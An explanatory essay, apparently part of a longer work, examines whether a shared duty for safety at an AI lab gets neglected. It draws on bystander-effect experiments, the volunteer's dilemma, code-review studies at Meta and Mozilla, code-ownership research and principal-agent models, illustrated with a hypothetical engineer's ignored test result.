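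Researchers invited psychology students at New York University to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom, each from a separate room, supposedly to spare them embarrassment. The experimenter said he would not be listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, for about two minutes, and every voice except the real student's was a recording. One recorded speaker hesitantly admitted that he was prone to seizures. During his second turn he began to stammer and choke, asked for help, said he was going to die and fell silent. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and find an assistant in the corridor, and they ended the session after six minutes.

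Among students who believed that they alone could hear him, 85 per cent reported the seizure before his voice cut out. This fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. Average response times in the three groups were 52, 93 and 166 seconds. Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually went for help, but 38 per cent of those who thought there were four others never did. No student who had waited three minutes went for help after that.

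Darley and Latané gave three reasons why the presence of other people might have this effect. Responsibility for helping is shared instead of falling on one person. Blame for not helping is also shared, so each person expects less of it, which is a loss of accountability as the term is used here. And when people can't see one another, each may reasonably assume that someone has already gone for help and that a second call for help would only get in the way. Only the third reason is a guess about facts. A lab could remove it by showing who has picked up a problem, but the lab would still have to deal with the other two.

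The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether he was all right when the experimenter came in. The researchers had the impression that these students were still deciding whether to help. Scores for alienation, manipulativeness and a sense of social responsibility did not predict who would help, which suggests that a company may not be able to make a shared duty work by hiring conscientious people.

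When the researchers asked, the students said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. The comparison between the groups shows that it did affect them. A staff survey asking "Would you speak up if you saw a safety problem?" could therefore produce honest but very misleading answers.

In one variation, the other listener said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in hospital emergency wards. All five women in this variation still went for help with the seizure, about as quickly as the women paired with an ordinary student. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and fetching help needs no medical knowledge. Reading transcripts for signs of a security weakness does need expertise, so an engineer has a better reason to leave it to a specialist.

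The main comparison was also small, with 52 women. Thirteen were in the lone condition and 13 in the largest group, so 85 per cent was eleven people and 31 per cent was four.

### How large the effect is

Later experiments found a weaker effect on average. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from studies done between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 of a standard deviation. If readiness to help follows a bell curve and half of all people would help when alone, about 36 per cent would help with others present. On the same bell-curve assumption, the drop in the seizure experiment was more than four times as large in standard deviations.

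The effect also varies a good deal around that average. It was weaker in dangerous situations, perhaps because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt. Peter Fischer and three colleagues had found an example of this a few years earlier, according to a British Psychological Society summary of their study. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

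The presence of other people also discouraged helping less when the bystanders knew one another, and when the others were real participants free to react rather than actors told to do nothing. Real bystanders sometimes act, so experiments with passive actors overstate how much other people's presence usually discourages helping.

An odd test result is more like the skinny man than the brute. Eleven bad runs in 400 could easily be nothing, nobody is screaming, and any harm would happen to strangers months later. That suggests a strong bystander effect, but Dana's readers know one another, which should weaken it. We can't tell from the meta-analysis which would matter more at a frontier lab, because most of the experiments it averages had neither feature.

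### When the group helps more than its members

A victim needs only one bystander to help. If n bystanders act independently and each has a probability p of having helped by a certain moment, the probability that at least one has helped by then is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Darley and Latané used this formula to calculate how their victim would have fared with real groups of listeners.

There was an 85 per cent chance that a lone listener had gone for help by the time the victim's voice cut out. With two listeners at 62 per cent each, the chance that at least one would go is 86 per cent, and with five at 31 per cent each, it is 84 per cent. Each individual became much less likely to help as the group grew, but the additional listeners made up for it almost exactly. The victim still lost time, since about half of the lone listeners had gone for help after 45 seconds, when none of those who believed that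 four others were listening had moved.

Someone seems even more likely to step in during a street fight. Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated arguments to serious violence, with an average of 16 bystanders. In 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, at least one bystander did something to calm the situation or help a victim, and the rate did not detectably differ between the three countries. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by about 1.1. If the odds were 4 to 1 (80 per cent) with a handful of people watching, ten more would raise them to roughly 10 to 1 (91 per cent).

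This finding is encouraging for victims of public violence, but it does not refute the bystander effect. The researchers say they did not test whether each person was less likely to act in company than alone. On average, fewer than four of the sixteen people present intervened. The footage also came from nightlife and business districts, where some of the bystanders had probably been drinking, and it can show only a correlation between crowd size and intervention.

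The study also counted small acts as intervention, including a calming gesture with an open hand. By a similar standard, Dana's channel did very well, with fourteen replies in nine days. When sixty people see a problem, someone is likely to respond. But the street footage provides little evidence about whether someone will then spend two or three days reading transcripts.

Philpot and colleagues also cite a 2008 reanalysis of older experiments by Daniel Stalder, who found that larger groups provided more help when the bystanders were apart but knew of one another. Together with the smoke experiment, this suggests that the term "bystander effect" tends to hide the difference between sharing a duty and seeing others do nothing. When people merely share a duty, each person acts later and less often, but the victim may be no worse off. A group can fail when its members watch one another do nothing,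 as the students in the smoky room did. For a lab, a calm tone in a channel may therefore be more dangerous than a large number of readers.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Waiting can also be a sensible choice for people who are neither confused nor embarrassed. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game and linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described. Each of N people decides, without consulting the others, whether to act. If at least one person acts, everyone receives a benefit b, and each person who acted loses a smaller amount c. If nobody acts, nobody receives anything.

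Each person would rather wait if they knew somebody else would act, but would rather act if they knew nobody else would. With N people, the game therefore has N equilibria in which exactly one person acts, where an equilibrium means that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. But as Diekmann (1993) observed, people usually can't reach one of these without coordinating, because somebody has to settle who volunteers.

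If people can't coordinate and nothing distinguishes them, only one equilibrium remains, in which everyone stays passive with the same probability, q. Comparing the two choices gives q.

- A person who acts receives b − c for certain.
- A person who waits receives b unless all the other N − 1 people wait as well, which happens with probability q^(N−1). On average, waiting is therefore worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)).

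If acting were worth more, everyone would act, and then each person would do better to wait. If waiting were worth more, everyone would wait, and then each would do better to act. People will mix the two choices only if both are worth the same:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

Dividing by b and rearranging gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so each person stays passive with probability

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts when all N people stay passive, which has probability q^N, or

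(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose acting costs a tenth of the benefit to each person, so c/b is 0.1. A person alone always acts, because the benefit exceeds the cost and there is nobody else to do it. The formulas give the values in the other rows.

| People who could act | Chance that each stays passive | Chance that nobody acts | Average number who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
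| 5 | 56.2% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 95.4% | 9.5% | 2.3 |

Each person becomes much less likely to act as the group grows, but the chance that nobody acts never goes above 10 per cent. Because q^(N−1) = c/b, each person faces the same 10 per cent chance that all the others will wait, whatever the size of the group. For nobody to act, that person has to wait too, so the overall chance is always below c/b. It is far below in a group of two and only slightly below in a group of fifty. Dana's sixty readers would all fail to act 9.6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than fifty would. Most of the increase in risk has happened by the time a handful of people share the duty.

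The ceiling depends on how burdensome it is to act. If the burden were half as large as the benefit, two people would both stay passive 25 per cent of the time, and sixty people would all do so 49 per cent of the time. Two colleagues facing a burdensome job are thus less reliable than sixty facing an easy one. A lab might gain more from building a tool that pulls up the right transcripts in a minute than from cutting the channel from sixty readers to ten.

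Diekmann noted that, in equilibrium, waiting for others brings no higher expected gain than always acting. Each person can expect b − c on average either way.

The game assumes that each person would find it worthwhile to act if nobody else did, which may not be true of Dana's colleagues. Acting would take an engineer two or three days of work. In the game, the engineer weighs that work only against what they would personally gain if somebody found the weakness, not what the lab or the public would gain. If the personal gain isn't worth the work, the engineer won't read the transcripts even when nobody else could. The critics can't blame diffusion of responsibility for that, because the number of possible readers makes no difference.

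### What happened when people played it

The prediction that larger groups fail more often agrees with a well-known claim by the economist Mancur Olson. *Let George Do It* quotes him as saying that larger groups are less likely to act to obtain "even a minimal amount" of something that would benefit all their members. The prediction has done poorly in laboratory experiments.

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Goeree, Holt and Smith had groups of different sizes play the game. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell as the groups grew, although the theory predicts a rise. The researchers explained this with a model in which people's choices are partly random.

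In a large group, a little randomness in how people behave can greatly reduce the chance that nobody acts. With fifty people, if the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit, each person acts only 4.6 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and the chance that nobody acts is 9.5 per cent. If each person instead acts 10 per cent of the time, out of kindness, boredom or a misreading of the rules, that chance drops to about half of one per cent. The theory's gloomy prediction for large groups therefore depends on almost everyone acting about as rarely as the equilibrium requires.

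In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, Campos-Mercade reports an experiment where people could choose both whether and when to help. Bystanders helped immediately when alone. In larger groups, each bystander helped later and less often, but the person in need still got help sooner and more often. A model with both selfish and altruistic bystanders could explain this, because a larger group is more likely to include an altruist who doesn't wait to see what the others do. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar result from experiments on giving money away. Individuals gave less often when others could also give, but the recipients ended up with more.

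These results weaken the critics' case where a single small act is enough. If a lab only needs one of sixty people to press a button marked "investigate", somebody will probably press it. The results are much weaker evidence about work that takes days, that several people must do in sequence, or that appears from outside to have already begun.

### Volunteering and speaking up at work

*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports the closest workplace test of the game, which found no effect of team size. The researchers hired more than 2,000 people on a German online labour market to rate user comments for hate speech. After a first round of 30 comments, they told each worker that their team needed one volunteer for another round. If anyone volunteered, every member would receive 90 cents. The teams had 3, 30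 or 300 members, and workers did not learn whether anyone else had already volunteered.

Between 51 and 55 per cent of workers volunteered, whatever the size of the team. About 93 per cent could recall the team's size afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked it, and a repeat with 2,733 people gave nearly the same result. The workers did respond to incentives. 68 per cent agreed to do the second round when the bonus depended only on their own decision, compared with 27 per cent when there was no bonus. Having teammates therefore seems to have reduced volunteering, but 299 teammates reduced it no more than two did.

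Workers who thought a teammate would volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, although in the standard game a person who is confident that somebody else will volunteer should stay out. The researchers suggest that people saw volunteering as the normal thing to do and didn't want to seem lazy, but they acknowledge that something else might have influenced both the expectation and the choice. If their explanation is right, a lab where people can see colleagues following up problems may get more follow-up, and defenders of a shared duty can fairly cite the finding as evidence for safety culture.

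Hillenbrand and colleagues think the purpose of the work also mattered, because the ratings were for real research on hate speech. In a further experiment with 338 people, they told some workers that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among those workers, volunteering fell from 71.9 per cent in teams of three to 55.1 per cent in teams of thirty. Among workers who thought the ratings would be useful, it fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent, which was not statistically significant. These results support the explanation less than they appear to, because the experiment, with roughly 85 people in each of its four groups, was too small to show that a fall of 17 points differs from a fall of 9.

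The experiment also removed most of the steps at which Dana's colleagues got stuck. The employer told each worker about a job, explained how to do it and asked for a yes or no, so nobody had to notice anything, judge whether it was serious or work out what to do next. Dana shared the result with sixty people but didn't ask any of them a question they had to answer.

Employees who must decide for themselves whether to raise a problem behave more like the bystanders in the 1968 studies. In *The Voice Bystander Effect* (2019), Insiya Hussain and colleagues combined a study of teams at a large company with two experiments. They found that employees were less likely to take information to a manager when they believed more of their colleagues also had it. The result is an open secret that everyone on the team knows except the manager. Posting a problem in a large channel can make this worse, because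 every reader then knows that all the others know.

This finding and the one from the labour market concern different acts, so they don't contradict each other. A manager gains nothing from hearing about the same fault twice, so an employee who expects a colleague to have mentioned it has a good reason to stay quiet. A company that still wants reports has to tell its staff that duplicates are welcome, or show them what others have already reported. Meta has run an experiment on a related problem, code reviews assigned to a group.

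For their 2023 paper *"It's Everybody's Role to Speak Up... But Not Everyone Will"*, Caitlin Lancaster and colleagues interviewed people who build AI systems about who should deal with bias in them. The title is close to Feigenbaum's sentence about quality, but the interviews pointed to problems besides diffusion. Some professionals were unsure what counted as bias, and others had the technical skill to act but not the standing or support within their organisation. In terms of the five steps, the first group had trouble judging the problem and the second had trouble acting on it. A clearer sense of duty would not have solved either difficulty.

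Interviews can't measure how much the presence of colleagues changes what a person does, because the students in Darley and Latané's experiments sincerely denied that the presence of other people had affected them. Interviews are better at finding obstacles that people are aware of, which the laboratory experiments mostly left out.

### Colleagues and strangers

The students in the seizure experiment could not speak to one another, and Darley and Latané thought that communication might have counteracted the diffusion. Diekmann likewise concluded that the game has a definite rational solution only when the players can communicate freely, because they can then agree on a volunteer. Dana's colleagues could talk whenever they liked, but none of them offered in their fourteen replies to read the transcripts. Being able to coordinate doesn't help colleagues much if each believes that somebody else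 has already done it.

The two cases also differ in how much time people have to act. A student who hesitates during a seizure can miss the chance to help within minutes. Dana's colleagues have nine days, and the product manager might remember the thread over the weekend and ask who is handling it. But a seizure requires an immediate decision, whereas each of the sixty people who got the message can keep planning to open the file tomorrow until the model has shipped.

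Colleagues also know who is good at what. In Diekmann's original volunteer's dilemma, everyone faces the same cost, so no one is the obvious volunteer. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe a later version in which costs differ and each person knows only their own. In that version, people with low costs act and the others leave it to them. The engineer who fixed the file-handling code last year might find the fault in an hour. If the others know that, the group has an obvious volunteer, but if they only suspect that someone among the sixty could fix it that easily, they have another reason to wait.

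Unlike most strangers on a street, colleagues will work together again. Someone who always leaves the dull work to others gets a reputation for it, and someone who helps can expect help in return. These incentives should make people more willing to act than the laboratory results suggest. This is consistent with the weaker effect Fischer et al. found among bystanders who knew one another.

But colleagues also remember false alarms. An engineer who delays a launch over a scoring bug may hear about it for a year, or in some companies face retaliation, whereas a student who reports a fake seizure only has an awkward minute with an experimenter. The engineer who reads the transcripts this time may also become the person everyone expects to read them, which is a further reason not to volunteer again. And if somebody has stepped in on each of the last ten occasions, the readers of Dana's message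 have good reason to expect the same this time, because nobody has told them that the person who usually did it left in March.

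## What happens when engineering work is assigned to a group

Programmers often assign code review to a team instead of a person, and the software they use for it records what happens next. A programmer who wants to change a company's software submits the change, and at least one experienced colleague must read it before it goes into the main body of code. At Meta, the programmer writes a summary and a test plan and chooses the reviewers. The reviewers get a message, ask questions and request corrections, sometimes over several rounds, until one of them accepts the change.

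An engineer who changes code can ask one person or a whole team to review it. Some choose a team because any member could do the review, others because the change affects code that belongs to people they don't know. Everyone on the team then has the same duty. The software logs when a request goes out, when somebody accepts the change and how long reviewers look at it, so researchers can measure the drawbacks of a shared duty far more easily than they could in a channel like Dana's.

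### Meta's experiment

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a test Meta ran in spring 2023 to see whether the bystander effect was slowing its code reviews. Meta randomly divided 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. When an author in the first group asked only a team for a review, the request went to the team as usual. In the second group, the software also assigned one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest for that change. The ranking depended mostly on how long a candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier work and how many reviews the candidate usually received, and little on whether the candidate had written any of the code.

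Naming a person as reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6 per cent. That time included both waiting and reading, but not the time the author spent making corrections. The researchers also checked whether named reviewers were skimming, and found no significant difference in how long reviewers spent looking at each change. One developer worried that the named people would neglect their other reviews, but the researchers found no significant slowdown in changes that already had an individual reviewer. Meta then adopted the system for every change that an author had assigned only to a team.

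Meta randomly chose which authors got a named reviewer, so easier changes or more persistent authors can't explain the result. The experiment is good evidence from a real workplace that adding a named reviewer speeds up reviews. But the software also chose someone who suited the change, so it may have helped by finding an expert the author had never heard of, whether or not that expert felt more responsible than the rest of the team. Meta could have separated these explanations by naming an arbitrary team member for some changes. The difference doesn't matter to a manager who only wants faster reviews, but the critics' argument depends on the named reviewer feeling more responsible.

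Teams without a named reviewer still did their reviews, but more slowly. Naming a reviewer saved only a modest amount of time, less than one would expect if nobody had felt responsible for the reviews.

### Group requests at Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also lets authors ask either a group or an individual for a review. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. In theory, a shared queue is faster because whoever is free can take the next task. But research cited in the paper, from places such as supermarkets and hospital emergency departments, suggests that people often work faster when tasks are addressed to them personally.

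The researchers analysed 66,318 changes to Firefox. The first review request went only to a group for 33.2 per cent of them, only to individuals for 62.7 per cent, and to both for the rest. After allowing for the size of the change, the author's experience and many other factors, group requests led to acceptance about three and a half hours sooner. But the type of request accounted for only 0.04 per cent of the variation that their statistical model explained, compared with 47 per cent for the number of versions the author submitted.

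The difference in quality was larger. Mozilla tracks regressions, errors that break something that used to work, and had traced at least one to 25.6 per cent of the changes. The odds of a regression were 30 per cent lower after a group request than after an individual one. If a change had a 25 per cent chance of causing a regression after an individual request, a similar change would have about a 19 per cent chance after a group request.

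Changes sent to groups and changes sent to individuals both received an average of 1.16 completed reviews, so the number of reviews doesn't explain the difference. Kucera and colleagues also couldn't explain it by the type of task, the length of the discussion, the author's experience or Mozilla's automatic rules for requesting reviews. Their remaining explanation is the way groups choose a reviewer. An author who names somebody has to guess who would review the change well, while a group member who takes it on may do so because they know that code or have time to read it properly. The researchers say that this needs more research.

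The researchers also showed their results to nine Mozilla developers with at least ten years' experience, five in a discussion and four through a survey. The developers said that group requests help authors who don't know whom to ask, spread work that would otherwise fall on the same few experts, and give new reviewers a chance to learn. But they said asking a group gains little when only one member is qualified. On regressions, they pointed out that paid staff take on harder tasks under tighter deadlines, and that reviewers are stricter with volunteers, who may not be around later to fix what they broke. These differences between staff and volunteers can't explain the advantage of group requests, because staff used them slightly more often than volunteers did.

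Some Mozilla teams delete the group request once a member has picked up the change, so that nobody else spends time on it. The deletion also shows that one person is now responsible, a signal Dana's colleagues didn't have.

### Why both results can hold

The findings are in tension only on speed, because Rigby and colleagues did not measure how many bugs got through. Even on speed, the two teams timed different things. The Firefox times included the time authors spent rewriting their code, which can take much longer than waiting for a reviewer. A delay of the size that Meta removed could easily go unnoticed in those times.

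They also compared different arrangements. Meta kept the team and added a person, while the main Firefox comparison was between a group alone and individuals alone. The closest match to Meta's arrangement is the roughly 2,800 Firefox changes whose first requests went to both a group and individuals. These changes did not differ significantly in speed or regressions from those sent only to individuals, but they are a small part of the data and were not randomly assigned.

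The lack of random assignment is a bigger problem for the finding on quality. An author who knows that a change is delicate may ask the best expert by name, and delicate changes cause more regressions no matter who reviews them. Individual requests would then be associated with more regressions even if individual reviewers were better. Kucera and colleagues controlled for many factors, but they acknowledge that their interpretation assumes authors send similar changes to individuals and groups.

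Rigby and colleagues had seen that past records can be misleading. Before another trial, they calculated from old reviews that software favouring less busy reviewers would reduce the top-ranked reviewer's workload by 73 per cent. In the live trial the reduction was 18 per cent, because code authors passed over people who had time but didn't know the code.

The groups may have differed as well. Firefox has 43 teams, each responsible for particular functions or parts of the browser, such as cookies or the Android version, so a group request probably reaches people who know the code. Meta has tens of thousands of employees, and an engineer there may send a change to a team because they don't know who on it should review the change. Naming an expert should help more at Meta. If so, the Firefox result is encouraging for a small safety team that shares an inbox, but it is weak evidence about a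 duty spread over a whole company.

At both companies, a change also had to wait in a queue until someone accepted it, so its author had a strong reason to press the reviewers. Dana's lab lacked this advantage because the launch would go ahead unless somebody stopped it. The review studies can measure how long a listed task waits, but not how often a hazard is never listed.

### Code that many people change

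Well before Meta's experiment, researchers were asking whether code is worse when many people work on it. They usually defined the "owner" of a piece of code as whoever had made the largest share of the edits, though the company may never have made that person responsible for it.

The best-known study, *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011), examined the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. The researchers counted each component's minor contributors, people who had made less than 5 per cent of its changes. According to the results reproduced in Wilson's (2011) review of the paper, the number of minor contributors correlated at 0.86 with faults found before release in Vista and 0.93 in Windows 7. Component size, a more obvious explanation for faults, correlated at 0.75 and 0.70. For failures after release, the correlation with minor contributors was 0.70 in Vista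 but only 0.25 in Windows 7, for which Microsoft had few reports at the time. The link remained after the researchers controlled for size, complexity and the amount of change.

Critics of a shared duty can cite this finding, but it may have more to do with knowledge than with a weakened sense of duty. *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023) notes that minor contributors to one component were often major contributors to another that depended on it or that it depended on. Many were probably changing a neighbouring component they didn't know well so that their own code would work. Bird and colleagues recommended that such people talk to the experienced developers first and that reviewers check their changes more carefully. Both remedies would help someone who cares a great deal but doesn't know the code.

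Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams asked a similar question about security in open-source software, where programmers often quote Linus's law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In 2009 they found that in one version of the Linux kernel, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. The following year they added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability. These are correlations, and the central, complicated files that attract many developers may also attract more attackers.

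In 2014, Meneely and other colleagues studied code review, using 159,254 reviews from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Risky files may simply be given more reviewers, but the second finding suggests that reviewers' experience matters, and perhaps three of the sixty people in Dana's channel have ever traced a weakness of this kind.

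### What later studies found

The link between ownership and bugs has not held everywhere. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) describes a replication on open-source software that found a strong correlation in only half of the systems. The paper's own study of Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows supported the original result. Files in which nobody had made at least half of the changes had on average six times as many bugs as the others. The ownership measures were much better than the number of edits alone at identifying buggy files, which suggests that the link is not only due to busy files attracting more editors and more bugs. Even so, predictions based on ownership typically found only 38 per cent of the files with bugs.

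The most recent work gives less support to the original claim. In *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, Koana, Le and colleagues (2024) reviewed 79 papers and repeated some of the analyses on nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian provider of secure messaging for doctors and dentists. They found no strong link between bugs and either the number of minor contributors or the total number of developers. Only 52 developers had worked on the company's projects, so a newcomer could perhaps find the right colleague more easily than at Microsoft. Just three of the 79 papers came with both code and data, which makes the disagreements hard to resolve.

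Researchers don't all measure code ownership the same way. In *Code Ownership*, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024) compared two common methods on 25 releases of seven open-source systems. One method counts the changes each developer made during a release cycle, and the other counts the current lines each developer wrote. In five of the seven systems, the two methods agreed on none of the developers in a typical file. In the other two, they agreed on at most 40 per cent. Ownership measured by recent changes was more strongly linked to defects. The researchers therefore suggest using recent changes to find someone to fix a bug, and authorship of lines for questions of accountability. If a lab used authorship of lines to look up the owner of its file-handling code, it could get the name of someone who wrote most of it three years ago and no longer remembers how it works.

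Greiler and colleagues also interviewed engineers, whose answers bear more directly on whether safety can be everyone's job. The Office group discouraged strong ownership and wanted people to work across many files, but it made sure that an expert in the area approved each change. The engineers worried when they learned that several people had been changing a file they had thought belonged to one person, but not about files they knew were shared in this way.

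The researchers call the first arrangement collective ownership and suspect that the second is often non-ownership, in which many people make changes and nobody is accountable for the result. They did not count bugs separately for the two, so the idea that collective ownership is safer rests on the engineers' judgement. They advised teams to assign an owner wherever accountability is unclear, but not to impose strict ownership everywhere, because it stops knowledge from spreading. Other people could still change an owned file, as long as the owner knew about the changes.

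## Why safety work loses to work that is measured

An engineer who knows exactly which file or test she owns may still neglect it because her manager rewards her for other work, even if she isn't waiting for a colleague to do it. Economists have a model of this problem, which applies to any job that combines work a manager can measure with work a manager can't. The Microsoft employees who handled responsible AI as one part of a broader job were in this position.

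### Two tasks in one job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. A standard test can measure basic skills, but schools have no good measure of curiosity or creative thinking. Teachers paid by scores therefore have a reason to spend less time on whatever the test leaves out. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

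The model has an employer and an employee who divides her attention between several tasks. The version most relevant here has five assumptions.

- An hour spent on one task makes an hour on any other task equally more tiring.
- The employer sees only imperfect signs of how well the employee did each task, and for some tasks sees nothing.
- Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result.
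- The employee dislikes risk, so the employer must pay her more if luck affects her earnings.
- She enjoys work up to a point and needs rewards only to go beyond it. Up to that point she doesn't mind how she divides her time, and will do as the employer asks.

An employer who can't measure a task can't pay for it directly, and can use pay to encourage it only by rewarding competing tasks less. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can see whether a builder finishes on time but can't judge the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for speed, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

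The other remedy is to separate the jobs. One worker takes the tasks that are easy to measure and receives strong rewards, while another takes the rest and receives weaker ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should do this even if the two workers are identical to begin with.

Pay in American fast-food chains fitted the model. Franchise owners kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explained that a manager who doesn't own the restaurant might pursue this month's sales at the expense of the restaurant's long-term value. This pattern doesn't test their theory, though, because people who buy a franchise may differ from people who apply to manage a company-owned restaurant.

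### Where forty hours go

Suppose Dana works 40 hours a week. An hour of feature work earns her 1 point at her performance review and is worth 1 point to the company. An hour of safety testing is worth 1.5 points to the company but earns her only 0.2, because her manager sees little of it. Only the first ten hours of testing each week are useful.

The company would like Dana to spend 30 hours on features and ten on testing, which would earn the company 30 + 15 = 45 points and Dana 30 + 2 = 32. If she spends the whole week on features, she and the company each get 40. She would have to give up a fifth of her score to make the company 5 points better off. If she cares only about her score, she does no testing, even if her manager sincerely tells her that safety is everyone's job.

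If Dana gets flat pay that no longer depends on her score, she has no reason to prefer features and will do ten hours of testing when her manager asks. But she may also work less hard. If she puts in H hours of real effort, the company gets H − 10 from features and 15 from testing, for a total of H + 5. That is more than the original 40 if H is above 35, so the company gains as long as her effort drops by less than five hours.

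Dana's manager might measure testing better by reading test reports, and raise the credit for it to 0.9 points an hour. Dana's choice wouldn't change, because features would still earn more credit. At 1.1 points, she would spend all 40 hours testing, 30 of them uselessly, and the company would get only 15 points. The manager therefore has to stop giving credit after the ten useful hours, which requires distinguishing useful testing from padding. Real people don't switch so abruptly, but a lab that rewarded the number of tests run could expect a lot of easy tests.

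A company can make testing a separate job. Suppose four engineers have 160 hours between them and 40 hours of useful testing to do. If one tests full time on flat pay and the others build features, the company gets 120 points from features and 60 from testing, for a total of 180, or 45 per engineer. This assumes that the tester finds as many faults as the people who wrote the code would. If an hour of the tester's time were worth only 1 point, the total would be 160, no better than before.

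| Arrangement, per engineer | Hours on features | Hours on testing | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Flat pay, full effort | 30 | 10 | 45 |
| Flat pay, 36 hours of effort | 26 | 10 | 41 |
| Testing earns 0.9 an hour | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Testing earns 1.1 an hour, without limit | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Testing earns 1.1 an hour, for the ten useful hours | 30 | 10 | 45 |
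| One full-time tester for every four engineers | 30 | 10 | 45 |

Defenders of a shared duty can fairly object that engineers care about more than their scores. Under the original reviews, Dana will do an hour of useful testing if she values it for its own sake at more than 0.8 points. A strong safety culture could raise her to that level without any change in pay. But if the company doubles the credit for features, the level she needs rises to 1.8. So whatever a lab tells its staff about safety, pushing them harder to ship means they have to care more about testing before they will choose to do it.

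The same calculation applies to the transcripts that nobody in Dana's channel opened. An engineer who spent 20 hours reading them would earn 4 points instead of 20.

### Rules instead of rewards

An employer can also restrict what people do with their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 per cent of the working day. They argue that rigid bureaucratic rules can be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. Dana's lab could forbid feature changes on Fridays, or refuse to launch anything without a completed test report. Under either rule, testing would hurt her review less, because she could no longer spend those hours on features that count toward it.

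Rules and separate jobs work less well when care is part of the task itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that an employer can't always separate quality from output, since a worker may be able to trade attention to detail for speed. Dana can extend the model to long files quickly or carefully, and a separate tester can't add the care afterwards. The attention model also assumes that tasks compete for a worker's attention. If writing the feature makes it much easier for Dana to test, rewarding features could lead to more testing.

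Critics of a shared duty might quote another of the model's results, which is that an employer who can divide many small tasks between two workers should never make both responsible for the same one. Anyone whose pay depends on a task bears some risk of bad luck, and the employer has to compensate them for it, so paying two people by the result of one task means paying that compensation twice. The result doesn't depend on either worker waiting for the other to act. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that a second worker contributes only more of the same effort. They leave out the main reason for code review, which is that a colleague may notice something the author can't see.

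### A share of the benefit

Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) identified a difficulty with rewarding a whole group for its joint results, which companies often do and which seems a natural way to pay for a shared duty. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) restates the problem as how to pay team members who can observe only the team's total output, not one another's effort.

If Dana takes extra care, she alone loses c. Her care adds B to the group's result, which all n members share equally, so she receives B/n. The group gains in total whenever B is greater than c, but Dana gains only if B is greater than n × c. In a group of sixty, if she loses 1 point by spending an hour on extra care and that hour adds 30 points to the result, the group is 29 points better off in total and Dana is half a point worse off.

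Dividing the money differently doesn't solve the problem. For Dana to take full account of the benefit, she would have to receive every extra point the group earned in full. The other 59 would each have to receive it in full too, but each point can be paid out only once. Showing her who is doing what wouldn't help either, because she doesn't gain from taking care even when she knows that nobody else will.

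Holmstrom's solution was to stop paying out everything the team produces. For example, the company could pay each of the sixty people 5 points if the group's result reached the level that full care would produce, and nothing if it fell short. Anyone who skipped the extra hour would then save 1 point and lose 5. But a person who expects a colleague to skip the hour has no reason to work it, because the bonus would be lost anyway.

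*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that this kind of contract generally fails to produce the ideal effort when people dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one after a poor result, can work in more cases than any other contract that pays out exactly what the team earns, but a lab seems unlikely to adopt it. More practically, *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) showed that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only their joint output. In a team of five, Dana would get 6 points from her 30-point hour and give up 1.

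All these contracts need a result that somebody can observe. An unsafe model can look exactly like a safe one on launch day, and may still look that way for months until somebody finds the weakness. A group bonus for avoiding accidents would pay careful teams and lucky ones the same.

### Meta moves risk decisions to product teams

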